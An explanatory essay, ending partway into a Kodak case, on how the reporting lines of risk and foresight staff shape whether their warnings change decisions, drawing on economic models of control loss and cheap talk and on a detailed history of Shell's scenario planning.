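# Reporting lines of risk and foresight staff, and whether their warnings change decisions

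## What a reporting line is and how it can affect a warning

Many large organisations employ people to anticipate harm or loss. Banks have risk officers, aerospace firms have safety engineers, some industrial companies have had foresight teams that study how markets or technology might change, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have staff who test new models for dangerous abilities. Few of these people hold the decision right, which is the recognised power to approve, delay or stop something. They usually advise someone else who does. They typically produce warnings, which are statements that a harm or loss is possible and that the organisation should reconsider a current plan.

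A person's reporting line is the chain of managers who set that person's work, pay and promotion and who normally pass on their findings. It affects who hears a warning, how late, and in what words. Because the same managers control pay and promotion, it also affects what staff are willing to write down. Organisations often respond to a failure by moving risk staff closer to the top, or out of the unit whose work they check. It is hard to establish whether such a move changes later decisions.

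### The placements, in one invented company

Tarn is an imaginary battery maker with a home-storage division, a vehicle division, a chief executive and a board. The home-storage division plans to launch a new battery in spring. A risk analyst comes to believe the battery's cells could catch fire in hot garages.

An embedded unit is a risk or foresight team that reports to the head of the business, programme or research group it assesses. The analyst belongs to one if he reports to the head of the home division. He then sees the test benches every day, but the person who sets his salary has promised the chief executive a spring launch. If he works for a head of risk at headquarters, he belongs to a central unit, which serves top executives and sits outside the units it assesses. A central unit can also have a board-level line, which is a right or duty to report to the board or one of its committees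 without going through the chief executive. Tarn's head of risk could have such a right and still depend on the chief executive for pay.

A dotted line, named for how it is drawn on organisation charts, is a secondary reporting line that gives access or guidance but no control over pay and promotion. Suppose the analyst works for the home division and has a dotted line to the head of risk, who receives copies of his reports and advises him on methods but has no say in his next raise. If the two managers swapped these roles, he could keep the same desk and colleagues, but the head of risk would control his pay and promotion. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes a similar double arrangement at JP Morgan Private Bank, where risk managers sat inside the business and reported both to its executives and to a central risk function.

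### Being heard and changing a decision

Uptake is the degree to which people receive a warning, understand it, discuss it and change a decision because of it. At Tarn, the chief executive receives the warning when the analyst's memo reaches her. She understands it when she can say which cells are at risk, at what temperature, and how the launch plan would have to change. People with the decision right discuss it when they weigh the fire risk against the cost of delay. The decision changes only when Tarn postpones the launch, adds a cooling vent or drops the cell.

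A warning can pass any of these stages and fail at the next. Documents record the early stages best, because presentations and meetings leave slides and minutes. A statement that the board had a briefing on some danger therefore usually shows only that the board received the warning. At the last stage, a decision made for another reason can look like uptake. For example, Tarn might postpone the launch because a supplier is late.

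An unchanged decision is not always a failure. The chief executive might read the memo, order a test and find that garages never get hot enough. If a company changed course at every warning, its most worried employee would in effect set its strategy. Under a good reporting line, sound warnings change decisions more often than unsound ones do. Judging whether this happens requires knowing how well the evidence available at the time supported each warning.

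### Loss through layers

The simplest account of how a reporting line damages a warning comes from the economist Oliver Williamson. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) argues that control loss keeps firms from growing without limit. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Some content is lost as instructions pass down the hierarchy and as information, including warnings, passes up.

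Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person in a chain retold or redrew what the previous person had produced. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reprints the relevant passages. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had copied it in turn. Bartlett noticed that participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. A warning can thus change beyond recognition even if nobody who passes it on wants to suppress it.

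If each hand-over preserves the same fraction of a warning's force, the fraction that reaches the top is that number raised to the power of the number of hand-overs. Suppose three managers stand between Tarn's analyst and the chief executive, and each passes on 80 percent. The chief executive then receives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the warning's force. With two managers, 64 percent arrives. With three managers who each pass on 90 percent, about 73 percent arrives, so on these figures getting each manager to pass on more of the warning helps more than removing a layer.

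Williamson gave a further reason for control loss, which also counts against having everyone with a worry report to the top. An executive whose time is already full can take in new information only by giving up detail elsewhere. If every analyst at Tarn reported to the chief executive, no one would garble their memos, but she would have only a few minutes for each. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn calculate that a hundred workers need three levels if each manager handles ten people and four if each handles five. Fewer levels mean fewer retellings but less attention per person, so the net effect can be good or bad.

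The formula is more an illustration than a measurement, since nobody can measure the force of a warning. Williamson assumed that each level lost an equal share and that nothing lost was recovered, whereas a real chief executive can telephone the analyst and ask for the original memo. A bigger omission is that the formula treats every manager alike, although Williamson observed that control loss is worse where subordinates' goals differ from their superiors'. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), a mathematical study of chains in which every member chooses what to pass on, finds instead that for yes-or-no decisions a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much the person at the top learns, however many layers there are. Two intermediaries with strongly opposed preferences can block all information. Tarn could remove two of its three layers and gain nothing if the remaining manager was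 the one with a launch to protect.

Condensing a report can sometimes help. *Hierarchical Reporting, Aggregation, and Information Cascades* (2006) argues that people higher up are more willing to use their own judgement, rather than rubber-stamp what the level below proposed, when they receive only an overall recommendation instead of all the details.

### Why listeners discount a cautious adviser

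Without layers between them, the analyst speaks to the chief executive in person. Suppose she knows that the analyst always wants somewhat more caution than she does. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the analyst can tell her in this case.

In the standard version of their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1. At Tarn it could be the delay, as a fraction of a year, that the chief executive would choose if she knew everything the analyst knows. Before he speaks, she considers every value equally likely. She wants the delay to equal the true number, and he wants it to equal the true number plus b. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one that person prefers. He can say anything without penalty and she cannot check it, so economists call such communication cheap talk.

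An exact report cannot last under these conditions. If she believed his figure, he would add b to it. Knowing this, she would subtract b, and he would have a reason to add more. A vaguer report can last, in which he tells her only which range the truth lies in and she chooses the middle of that range. This works only if he has no reason to name the next range up. So when the truth lies on the boundary between two ranges, his preferred delay (the boundary plus b) must be halfway between their midpoints. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. If N ranges fill the interval from 0 to 1, the lowest has length (1 − 2N(N−1)b)/N, which is positive only when 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. The largest whole number N that meets this condition is the greatest number of distinct messages he can convey.

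| Difference in preferences, b | Most messages, N | Ranges he can convey | Delay she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 0.07; 0.30; 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.10; 0.10 to 1 | 0.05; 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

For b = 0.05, the most messages possible is three, because three give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is less than 1, while four give 1.2. For b = 0.2, the most is two, because two give 0.8 and three give 2.4. At b = 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, so only one message remains. It carries no information, so she chooses a delay of half a year whatever he says.

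The ranges are widest at the alarming end. With b = 0.2, the message that hardly any delay is necessary narrows the truth to one tenth of the scale, while the alarm covers the other nine tenths. This is a problem for people whose job is to warn, because a warning from a known worrier gives little information, much less than an all-clear from the same person.

*Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of this literature, shows that cheap talk always has an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on alone) in which the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them, even when both want exactly the same thing. A company can therefore fall into the habit of ignoring its risk unit without any conflict of interest. The survey also shows that cheap talk conveys nothing if the speaker prefers the same action whatever the truth is. A risk unit that suffers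 for every accident but not for delay comes close to that position.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises laboratory studies in which people revealed less as preferences diverged, as the theory predicts, but often revealed more than its upper limit. The paper also reports an experiment with eight large language models as advisers. Under ordinary instructions, the models mostly announced the true number plus b, so a listener could recover the true number by subtracting b. N is therefore best read as the limit for entirely strategic advisers, and those with a professional habit of candour can reveal more.

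The reporting line affects b because b is the difference between the analyst's preferred delay and that of whoever he reports to. Suppose the analyst wants 0.05 more delay than Tarn's board would, and the head of the home division, who has a launch target to meet, wants 0.15 less than the board. The analyst can convey three messages to the board. He and the division head differ by 0.2, so with the same evidence he can convey only two messages to the division head, one of them little more than a general alarm.

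### Evidence that others can check

All of this applies to claims that the listener has to take on trust. A film of a cell burning at 45 degrees, with a procedure that any laboratory can repeat, is equally credible whether a worrier or an optimist presents it. Squintani (2025), in *Strategic Disclosure in Networks*, restates the economist Paul Milgrom's classic argument for such cases, in which the expert can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If the expert stays silent, the listener assumes whatever the expert would least like her to believe, so the expert does better to disclose everything.

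Squintani himself asks what happens when the evidence must pass through other people, and his answer is probably the sharpest formal argument for a reporting line that bypasses middle management. All of the evidence gets through only if the expert and every intermediary lean the same way relative to the person who decides. At Tarn, the analyst wants a longer delay than the chief executive does, and the division head wants a shorter one. When no test result reaches the chief executive, she could punish the analyst's silence by assuming that the cells are safe, or the division head's by assuming that they are dangerous, but she cannot assume both. A direct line from the analyst to the chief executive removes this problem.

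The argument relies on the chief executive knowing that the analyst has a result to show. Squintani cites related work in which full disclosure fails because experts learn the truth only some of the time. Much foresight also concerns markets or technologies ten years away, about which nobody can yet show proof. For claims that cannot be checked, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) found in *Hierarchical cheap talk* that a chain of intermediaries can improve on direct communication only if someone randomises between messages, and even then only sometimes.

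### Closeness, independence and who really decides

The theory so far favours distance from the division head, while the argument for embedding risk staff is based on what they know and how early they know it. After ten years of field research, Kaplan and Mikes concluded that the right arrangement depends on how fast the risks change. A spacecraft laboratory, whose risks come from known laws of nature, can use a panel of independent experts that meets once or twice a year. A stable electricity company can use a small central group that gathers managers' worries in workshops. For an investment bank, whose exposure can change with a single deal, they favour risk managers who sit beside the traders. One such manager at JP Morgan told them about portfolio managers who arrive with three trades that all add to the same kind of risk, and who nearly always redesign the trades when shown this. Such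 a warning changes a decision within one conversation, before anyone's reputation depends on the plan, whereas a monthly report from a central unit would have come too late. However, this evidence comes from observing individual firms, so it is more useful for understanding how each arrangement works than for measuring the difference between them.

Kaplan and Mikes warn that embedded risk managers may "go native" and become deal makers. In Crawford and Sobel's model, this means that b, the difference between the analyst's aims and the division head's, has shrunk. The division head now believes the analyst readily, partly because the analyst has come to want the same things. An analyst at headquarters stays outside the division and is paid independently of it, but he learns about the cells from whatever documents the division sends him.

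Access to the top can also matter less than it seems. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a matter does better to approve an informed subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly, even though she can always overrule it. Suppose Tarn's chief executive masters the details of one launch in five, and the division head masters nine in ten. The division head then effectively decides the launches that only he has mastered, which are 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the total, though he has no formal right to decide any of them. That share rises when the chief executive is overloaded or deadlines are urgent.

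A warning that goes to the chief executive may therefore miss the person who in practice decides. But if a central unit keeps her informed, she regains control, even if the unit has no veto. Aghion and Tirole also identify a drawback: a subordinate who expects the boss to intervene has less reason to investigate.

They also found that when interests differ widely, a subordinate has reason to withhold information that his boss could use to overrule him, while an independent agent gains from a better-informed boss. By "independent" they mean that the agent has the right to make the decision, which a separate department and salary do not give him. The expert panel at the spacecraft laboratory comes closer to this kind of independence, because it sets the reserves of time and money that each project must hold, and the laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover them.

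### Leaving

Risk staff whose warnings fail can resign. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, gave the standard terms for the choice. Exit is leaving, voice is staying and pressing for improvement, and loyalty is the attachment that keeps some people from leaving. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had treated voice as a burden, since it takes time, effort and sometimes money, and exit as generally no burden unless loyalty is present.

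Hirschman thought of exit and voice as hydraulic, so that pressure released through exit can no longer drive voice. The people most troubled by a plan are likely to be the first to leave a risk unit, which makes the unit calmer and easier to ignore. A resignation can still carry information, and it is harder to dismiss than another memo because the person gives something up, but outsiders can interpret it only if the person explains it. City Ethics, an organisation concerned with ethics in local government, holds that resignations have little or no effect without "voice after exit", and that most officials give private reasons when they leave. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a finding based on a count. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, an essay on Hirschman's book at fifty, gives the example of James Mattis, the American defence secretary who resigned in late 2018 over deep disagreements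 with the president and then refrained from public criticism until June 2020.

### Why cases mislead

Most of what is known about warnings inside companies comes from case histories. One of their faults, which more detail can't remove, is hindsight. Kaplan and Mikes remark that risks from outside a company tend to look obvious afterwards. Tarn's analyst might write forty memos in three years, one warning of a fire and the rest about floods, suppliers and lawsuits that never came to anything. After a fire, investigators search the files and find the memo that warned of it. The warning looks unmistakable to them, but it did not when it was one of forty. To judge whether the chief executive refused to listen or was merely busy, one needs the other thirty-nine memos as well.

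Famous stories are also a poor sample. People write books about ignored warnings that were followed by disaster and about teams that foresaw a crisis. When a warning works, there tends to be little evidence that it was needed. If Tarn fits the vent and no garage burns, nobody can later prove that one would have. The literature on warnings also leaves out disasters that no one inside the organization predicted. The well-known cases can therefore show how a reporting line might fail, but not how often it does.

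The hardest fault to correct in comparisons of reporting lines is that companies choose their own structures. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss keeps the decisions that matter most to her and those on which she cannot trust the subordinate, so how authority is divided already reflects stakes and trust. A chief executive who fears fires will probably both give the head of risk a line to the board and listen to the head of risk. Board-level lines would then be correlated with changed decisions even if the lines themselves had no effect. The error can also run the other way. If a company whose managers never listen to warnings appoints an independent risk officer after its first fire, the managers may still not listen, and independence will look useless.

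Better evidence would come from a reporting line that changed for a reason outside the firm, such as a law that gave risk officers access to the board in every firm above a certain size but not in slightly smaller ones. Even then, the change would tend to coincide with new staff, new money and a nervous board. Within a single company, the closest substitute is a comparison of two people who had the same evidence but different reporting lines, and such pairs are rare.

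## Shell: a central planning unit with access to the managing directors

From the late 1960s to the early 1980s, a small team at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in London studied the distant future and presented its conclusions directly to the company's top managers. The team's warning of a steep rise in the oil price, given before the 1973 crisis, is probably the most famous success in corporate foresight. Its other warnings seem to have changed very little. Shell therefore lets us compare how much different warnings influenced decisions while the reporting line stayed roughly constant. However, most of what people know about the famous warning comes from the planners who gave it.

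### Group Planning and the managing directors

Shell created its planning department, Group Planning, in 1959, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson 2021), a history based on the planners' surviving papers. Work on distant futures began modestly in 1965, when Jimmy Davidson, head of economics and planning for the exploration and production division, asked a company veteran named Ted Newland to start an activity called Long-Term Studies. Newland remembered being given a little cubicle on the 18th floor and told to think about the future. The work moved from the division to a central unit in 1967, when Davidson became Shell's first overall head of planning. Pierre Wack, head of planning at Shell's French company, joined Davidson and Newland in 1971 with the task of winning the attention of the most senior executives.

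These details come from *Living in the Futures* (2013) by Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work. Both had worked for Shell, Wilkinson on the scenario team. They write that Shell was unusually structured until 2005, with two parent companies, one British and one Dutch, two headquarters and no chief executive. A Committee of Managing Directors led the group by consensus and submitted its recommendations to the parent companies' boards for formal approval. Group Planning had good access to this committee. Several managing directors sponsored the scenario team, according to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in *strategy+business*.

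The managing directors' committee had less power than a chief executive would. Shell was made up of about 300 companies with 170,000 employees, and the national operating companies, which refined and sold oil in their own countries, had considerable autonomy. Shell Oil in the United States did all its own planning. A warning could therefore reach the managing directors in a single meeting without reaching the people who ordered refineries.

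### The scenarios that changed nothing

In 1965 Shell also introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system for planning everything from the oil well to the filling station six years ahead. It assumed steady growth. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, a *Harvard Business Review* article he wrote after he retired, explains how the planners came to distrust the system. A study of the year 2000 concluded that expansion could not continue and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead, and they reached much the same conclusion. There would soon be almost no spare production capacity, and the countries around the Arabian Gulf would have to supply whatever other countries could not. The Gulf countries would probably prefer to limit production and make their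 one valuable resource last longer.

The planners turned these findings into scenarios. A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, which managers use to test their plans without assuming that it will happen. In the first of the four 1971 scenarios, existing trends continued. In the second, producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, when they were due to renegotiate the Tehran agreement that fixed it. The others assumed slow economic growth and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Wack presented this work to top management and nothing happened. In *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, a history that uses Wack's papers and British government archives, Turnbull (2022) dates the presentation to June 1971 and counts only three scenarios, but agrees that nothing happened.

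The warning reached the executives undiluted, so loss through layers of management cannot explain the failure. Wack did not think they were afraid of uncertainty either. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling in places where there might be no oil. They could base those judgements on geological theory and comparisons with similar rock formations. The scenarios gave them four sets of figures and no grounds for believing one more than another, so they had no way to turn the warning into a discussion about a decision.

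The planners' own figures were also too low. Jefferson (2022), Shell's former chief economist, recalls in his memoir, *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, that David Barran, chairman of the British parent company, had asked Group Planning what oil would cost once the Tehran agreement expired. In a paper of January 1971, the planners could not conceive of a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985. Jefferson did not yet work for Shell, but he often travelled with Barran and says that he guessed $10 to $12. If so, the chairman got a much better answer from an acquaintance than from his planning department. This would support the view that formal channels make people timid, but it depends on one man's memory of a guess that turned out to be right.

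### What Wack altered

For the next round, the planners stopped combining uncertainties and asked what each producing country would want. They estimated that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so Iran would do better to raise prices than to pump more. The oil companies' plans implied that Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn it more than its government could usefully spend. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a pressing use for the money, so the countries that could meet the expected demand had little reason to do so.

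Turnbull also describes how Wack and his colleagues retreated to a monastery at Lurs, in France. Wack and Newland tried to frustrate Shell's senior executives there over four or five days because they believed the tension would make the executives more receptive. Few risk units get that much of their superiors' time.

In September 1972 Wack gave top management a three-hour presentation of six scenarios in two families.

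| Scenario | What it assumed |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil runs short around 1975 and private companies deal with the shortage |
| A2 | Oil runs short and governments intervene |
| A3 | Oil runs short and nobody finds a solution, so an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | About ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers accommodate each other and the world muddles through |
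| B3 | Three "miracles" supply all the oil anyone wants |

The planners believed in the A family of scenarios. They wrote the B family to show executives what would have to happen for their optimism to be justified. B3 required enormous discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to exhaust their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of the necessary discoveries at 30 percent in each region. If there were only three regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 percent. This approach got around listeners' habit of discounting warnings from known worriers, because the executives could check the optimistic case against their own experts' estimates without having to trust the planners' pessimism.

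Management then decided to use scenarios in Shell's central offices and larger operating companies, and to informally advise the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about what the planners expected. Wack and his colleagues next presented the scenarios to the next level of managers and thought they had won many of them over. But within months they found that "no more than a third" of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the warning. Wack does not say how he arrived at that fraction, so it is best treated as an informed impression.

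Wack concluded that managers act on a mental picture of their business, which he called their microcosm, and that a report doesn't change their behaviour unless it changes that picture. He came to see six scenarios as far too many, and regretted that these had no memorable names. His second article opens with him telling a well-known futurist that his own set of six was "impenetrable". *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of both articles, gives his later rule as at most four scenarios, ideally three. It also gives his tests for a good set, which were whether it left out anything important and whether it led anyone to act.

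According to Wack, the planners made the disruption their basic assumption in the 1973 round and wrote separate messages for different managers. They told managers who produced oil that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and managers who refined and sold it that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. They also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret having prepared too early. Five years was roughly how long it took to bring a new plant into service, and fifteen was roughly how long it took to pay for one.

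Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, argue that the first scenarios failed because a small group of central planners wrote them without involving enough top leaders, and that later scenarios had more effect because senior leaders felt they owned them. Shell's structure offers another explanation. The managing directors had accepted the 1972 warning, at least enough to act on it themselves, but most of the decisions it concerned belonged to operating companies whose managers had not worked through the analysis. All of these explanations could be true, and none requires any change in Group Planning's position within Shell.

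Jefferson gives a small example of a different outcome when a planner dealt directly with the people concerned. Around 1975, Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because demand seemed to be recovering. Jefferson met with its planners and persuaded them that customers were merely refilling their stocks. He had no authority over them, but he brought them an argument about their own market while they were deciding.

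### How much Shell foresaw before October 1973

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. Wack admits that the events of that month convinced the managers who still had doubts. It is almost impossible to tell what his redesign achieved, because most managers saw the improved scenarios and lived through the crisis within the same year.

Some of the improved scenarios may have come after the embargo. Wack calls the 1973 set "The Rapids", after the white water a canoeist has to prepare for. Jefferson writes that a colleague, Gareth Price, came up with the term and that it entered the scenario books in October 1974, a year after the embargo. According to the strategy+business profile, Wack coined it in 1975. Jefferson joined Shell in January 1974 and did not witness the earlier work, but he cites the scenario books by date and page, so his dates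 are probably more reliable than Wack's recollection.

According to the strategy+business profile, the planners warned in 1972 and early 1973 that oil could reach $10 a barrel. But according to Jefferson, the price reached only $6.15 in the most extreme case in the January 1973 scenario book. The best evidence of foresight is a 38-page paper from May 1973 on the oil market and the world economy. In it, the planners singled out one scenario as a threat to the industrialised countries, while conceding that it rested on "an extreme assumption". Group Planning therefore gave a serious written warning five months before the embargo. It was right about the direction of prices and largely right about the reasons, but it underestimated the size of the shock.

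### Which decisions changed

The usual example is refinery upgrading. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) bases its account on Kees van der Heijden, who later headed the scenario team. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refining, had noticed that a rise in the price of crude oil would affect its products differently. The price of petrol could rise with that of crude because drivers have no easy substitute, but the price of heavy fuel oil could not, because its users can switch to coal or gas. Refiners can break heavy products down into lighter ones by cracking, a costly process. Choufoer proposed that Shell build more cracking capacity, leave its heavy-fuel customers to competitors and convert the heavy oil into products that would hold their value.

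The scenarios supported an idea Choufoer already had by showing that the conditions in which his expensive plan would pay were likely. The general direction was not new either, since Wack remarks that Shell companies had long aimed to convert more of their oil than competitors did. Cabanes and colleagues write that Shell was ready when the crisis came, but they give neither dates nor sums for the investment, so it is unclear how much of it resulted from the warning. The scenarios seem to have had a real effect by strengthening Choufoer's case, but that effect depended at least as much on his having a plan and the standing to promote it as on the planners' access to the managing directors.

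The decision that people at Shell linked most directly to the planners turned out badly. The early scenarios suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Davidson later said that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in the group's coal and nuclear investments. By 1981 Shell had concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the share. Jefferson adds that some people had seen the problems of long construction times and safety as early as 1971. Judged only by whether managers acted on the planners' conclusions, this is Group Planning's clearest success, but a good reporting line also has to let doubts about those conclusions reach managers.

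Other claims are harder to check. Wack says the scenarios persuaded Shell to decentralise further, because each country was expected to react to the shock in its own way. According to the strategy+business profile, ordinary cost savings left Shell better placed when the crisis came. A Shell anniversary booklet puts the gains from the 1973 scenarios in the billions of dollars, from refineries and other installations that the company sold or decided not to replace, but does not name any of them.

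However, Wilkinson and Kupers say they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. Their admission carries weight because they were insiders who admired the practice and had spoken to nearly everyone involved. Andersson mentions a 1967 study in which BP, a rival, also foresaw limits on supply imposed by OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies warned governments too. The historian Bretton Fosbrook, whom Turnbull discusses, doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's strategy much and attributes their fame largely to business schools and self-promotion. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show that the scenarios did influence the company, although his own article is mainly about the British government.

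Showing that the warning changed Shell's course would require comparing the investments that Shell cancelled or approved between September 1972 and October 1973 with those of its competitors. Without that comparison, the most defensible reading is that the managing directors understood the warning and acted on part of it, while much of the rest of the company did not act until the crisis.

### Warning or persuasion

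Andersson doubts that the scenarios were mainly warnings. She argues that Shell used them to shape how managers, governments and the public imagined the future of oil. OPEC had begun to describe oil as a limited resource whose price should reflect its eventual exhaustion, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, made a similar case about natural resources in general. Both ideas threatened the oil companies with regulation or worse. In Andersson's account, the scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world led by markets and multinational companies with one in decline under state control.

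This reading fits the second of management's 1972 decisions rather well. Barran had already discussed some of the scenario work with the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in late 1971, and in October 1973 Wack and others visited the governments of oil-consuming countries. Turnbull shows that the planners wanted these governments to promote energy saving, partly so that producing countries would hesitate to nationalise the industry. A company that warns a government of a coming shortage is also lobbying if it would gain from the response it recommends.

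The two purposes can coexist, and the refinery and nuclear investments are difficult to explain if the scenarios were only for show. Andersson's sources are also biased. She used the Pierre Wack collection in Oxford, which Wack's colleague Napier Collyns founded and gave to the university, according to Oxford Futures Library's *Pierre Wack Memorial Library*. Planners' papers are likely to contain more about what planners hoped to achieve than about why the managing directors approved a particular refinery. Still, her argument matters for anyone who counts presentations as evidence of influence, since a company may give its foresight unit excellent access to top management because the unit's stories are useful outside the company.

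### The price fall of the 1980s

After a second price shock in 1979, most of the oil industry expected the price to go on rising, but Shell's planners disagreed. One of them, Mia de Kuijper, suggested that oil would become an ordinary commodity and that traders would set its price. In 1982 Newland recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to describe what was about to happen to OPEC. The oil price fell over the next three years and collapsed in 1986.

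This warning came from the same unit, had the same audience and was, if anything, more accurate than the one in 1972, but its effect is harder to find. The editors' introduction to Wack's first article reports that in 1981, when other companies were building up stocks after the Iran-Iraq war began, Shell sold its surplus oil before prices dropped. That decision was useful and easy to reverse. The strategy+business profile describes the warning but doesn't name any decision about the decade's larger commitments that followed from it. It also mentions very costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid. Wilkinson and Kupers say that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, but they mostly mean those about economic growth and global shifts of power, so their remark doesn't settle whether management ignored the price warning.

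The explanations they collected for the unit's loss of relevance have little to do with its placement; it had kept its access to the managing directors. Some people blamed the scenario team for not listening to executives' concerns, and others thought the scenarios dwelt on world affairs and neglected energy and Shell itself. Wack and Newland also left in 1982, and the unit lost their personal ties, which an organisation chart would not show. When van der Heijden took over the team in 1988, he introduced long interviews with Shell's leaders so that the scenarios would address what worried them. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent his first six months on more than a hundred such interviews, each lasting three or four hours.

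Andersson writes that by the 1980s the scenario planners had come to believe that the age of dependence on cheap fossil fuels was ending, and that this caused a rift with management. In 1972 planners and executives had wanted much the same thing for the company, although they disagreed about the facts, but ten years later they may no longer have agreed on what kind of company it should be. By Crawford and Sobel's reasoning, such a rift would have weakened the planners' warnings however direct their access was.

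### Climate warnings

Shell's internal work on climate change probably did not come from the same unit, so it does not make a clear third case. Jefferson records that a study called "The Greenhouse Effect" first appeared inside Shell in April 1986. A confidential report with the same title followed in May 1988. The report predicted that burning fossil fuels would profoundly disturb the climate, and said that the energy industry would have to work out what part to play, although only governments could tackle the issue as a whole.

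Andersson attributes the 1988 report to Group Planning in her main text, but in a footnote she credits it to a Greenhouse Effect Working Group, in a series of health, safety and environment reports for the Shell Environmental Conservation Committee. The report is also missing from the scenario archive, which contains almost nothing on the effects of carbon dioxide before the late 1980s. Most likely, specialists in another part of the company wrote it and knowledge of it did not spread far. It is unclear whether the managing directors discussed it.

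In the mid-1980s Lo van Wachem, the chairman of the Committee of Managing Directors, told Group Planning's scenario team to consider how concerns about sustainability would affect the energy business. In 1989 the team produced a scenario called "Sustainable World", in which a turn to clean fuels limits the growth of the energy business. Wilkinson and Kupers say that the process took years and eventually shaped opinion throughout the group. They point to a 1998 sustainability report, in which Shell became one of the first big energy companies to acknowledge the challenge of climate change. That public statement shows that Shell's leaders had taken in the warning by then. The evidence that it changed an investment is much weaker. Shell's booklet connects the scenarios with a move into Brazilian biofuel in 2011, more than twenty years after the confidential report.

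The chairman had asked for this work, so a lack of interest at the top cannot fully explain the slow response. The difficulty of acting on the warning seems more important. A manager who expected high oil prices could build a cracking unit and make more money from the same barrel. A manager who fully believed the greenhouse report would have had to ask whether Shell should produce less oil, and no refinery coordinator could propose that as a way to improve his results. The warnings also differed in how far off the harm was. The embargo came thirteen months after Wack's presentation in September 1972 and settled the argument, the price collapse came four years after Newland's recital, and the worst effects of a warmer climate were decades away. There is no way to tell how much each of these differences contributed, because there are so few cases and the main climate report came from a different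 group.

### The scenario team after 2005

In 2005 Shell merged its two parent companies and created the post of chief executive. Until then, scenarios had helped hold a loose federation together. Wilkinson and Kupers report that afterwards they dealt more with energy and less with society at large. The team also stopped producing scenarios on a regular schedule and began to revise or replace them as needed. Within days of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, it presented scenarios of recession and recovery to the executive committee. By Wilkinson and Kupers's count, Shell had come close to closing the scenario practice at least three times.

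By the time of the anniversary booklet, the team's leader, Jeremy Bentham, had the title of head of scenarios, strategy and business development. This suggests that he was much closer to decisions than Newland had been in his cubicle. He was also responsible for both the company's strategy work and the scenarios meant to test it, which could make an awkward scenario easier to act on or easier to leave out. Shell still presents scenarios on its website as an aid to present decisions. It is unclear whether the team still belongs to the strategy function and who decides its leader's pay and promotion.

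## Kodak: a study backed by the chief executive that did not redirect the company

Eastman Kodak dominated photographic film for about a century and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, after digital cameras and then smartphones had destroyed most of the demand for film. In 1981, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vince Barabba, had studied the threat with the chief executive's support and concluded that the company had about ten years to prepare. His study complicates the usual story that Kodak's managers refused to see the change coming. Kodak had the technology and much more time than Shell's managing directors, who were warned thirteen months before the oil embargo.

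### Warnings before 1981

Kodak made more of its profit from film than from cameras. Its founder, George Eastman, sold cameras cheaply because he expected each one to use at least twenty rolls of film. A camera that needed no film therefore threatened the profits that paid for the rest of the business.

Steve Sasson, a 24-year-old electrical engineer at Kodak, built the first portable digital camera in 1975. According to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, Vinokurova and Kapoor's (2025) history of Kodak's attempts to renew itself, he worked in the research laboratory of the Apparatus Division, which made photographic equipment. His job did not include giving warnings, but he and his manager, Gareth Lloyd, presented the camera to senior management several times. The managers doubted that customers would want to look at photographs on a television screen, and they objected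 to the poor resolution and likely price. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it.

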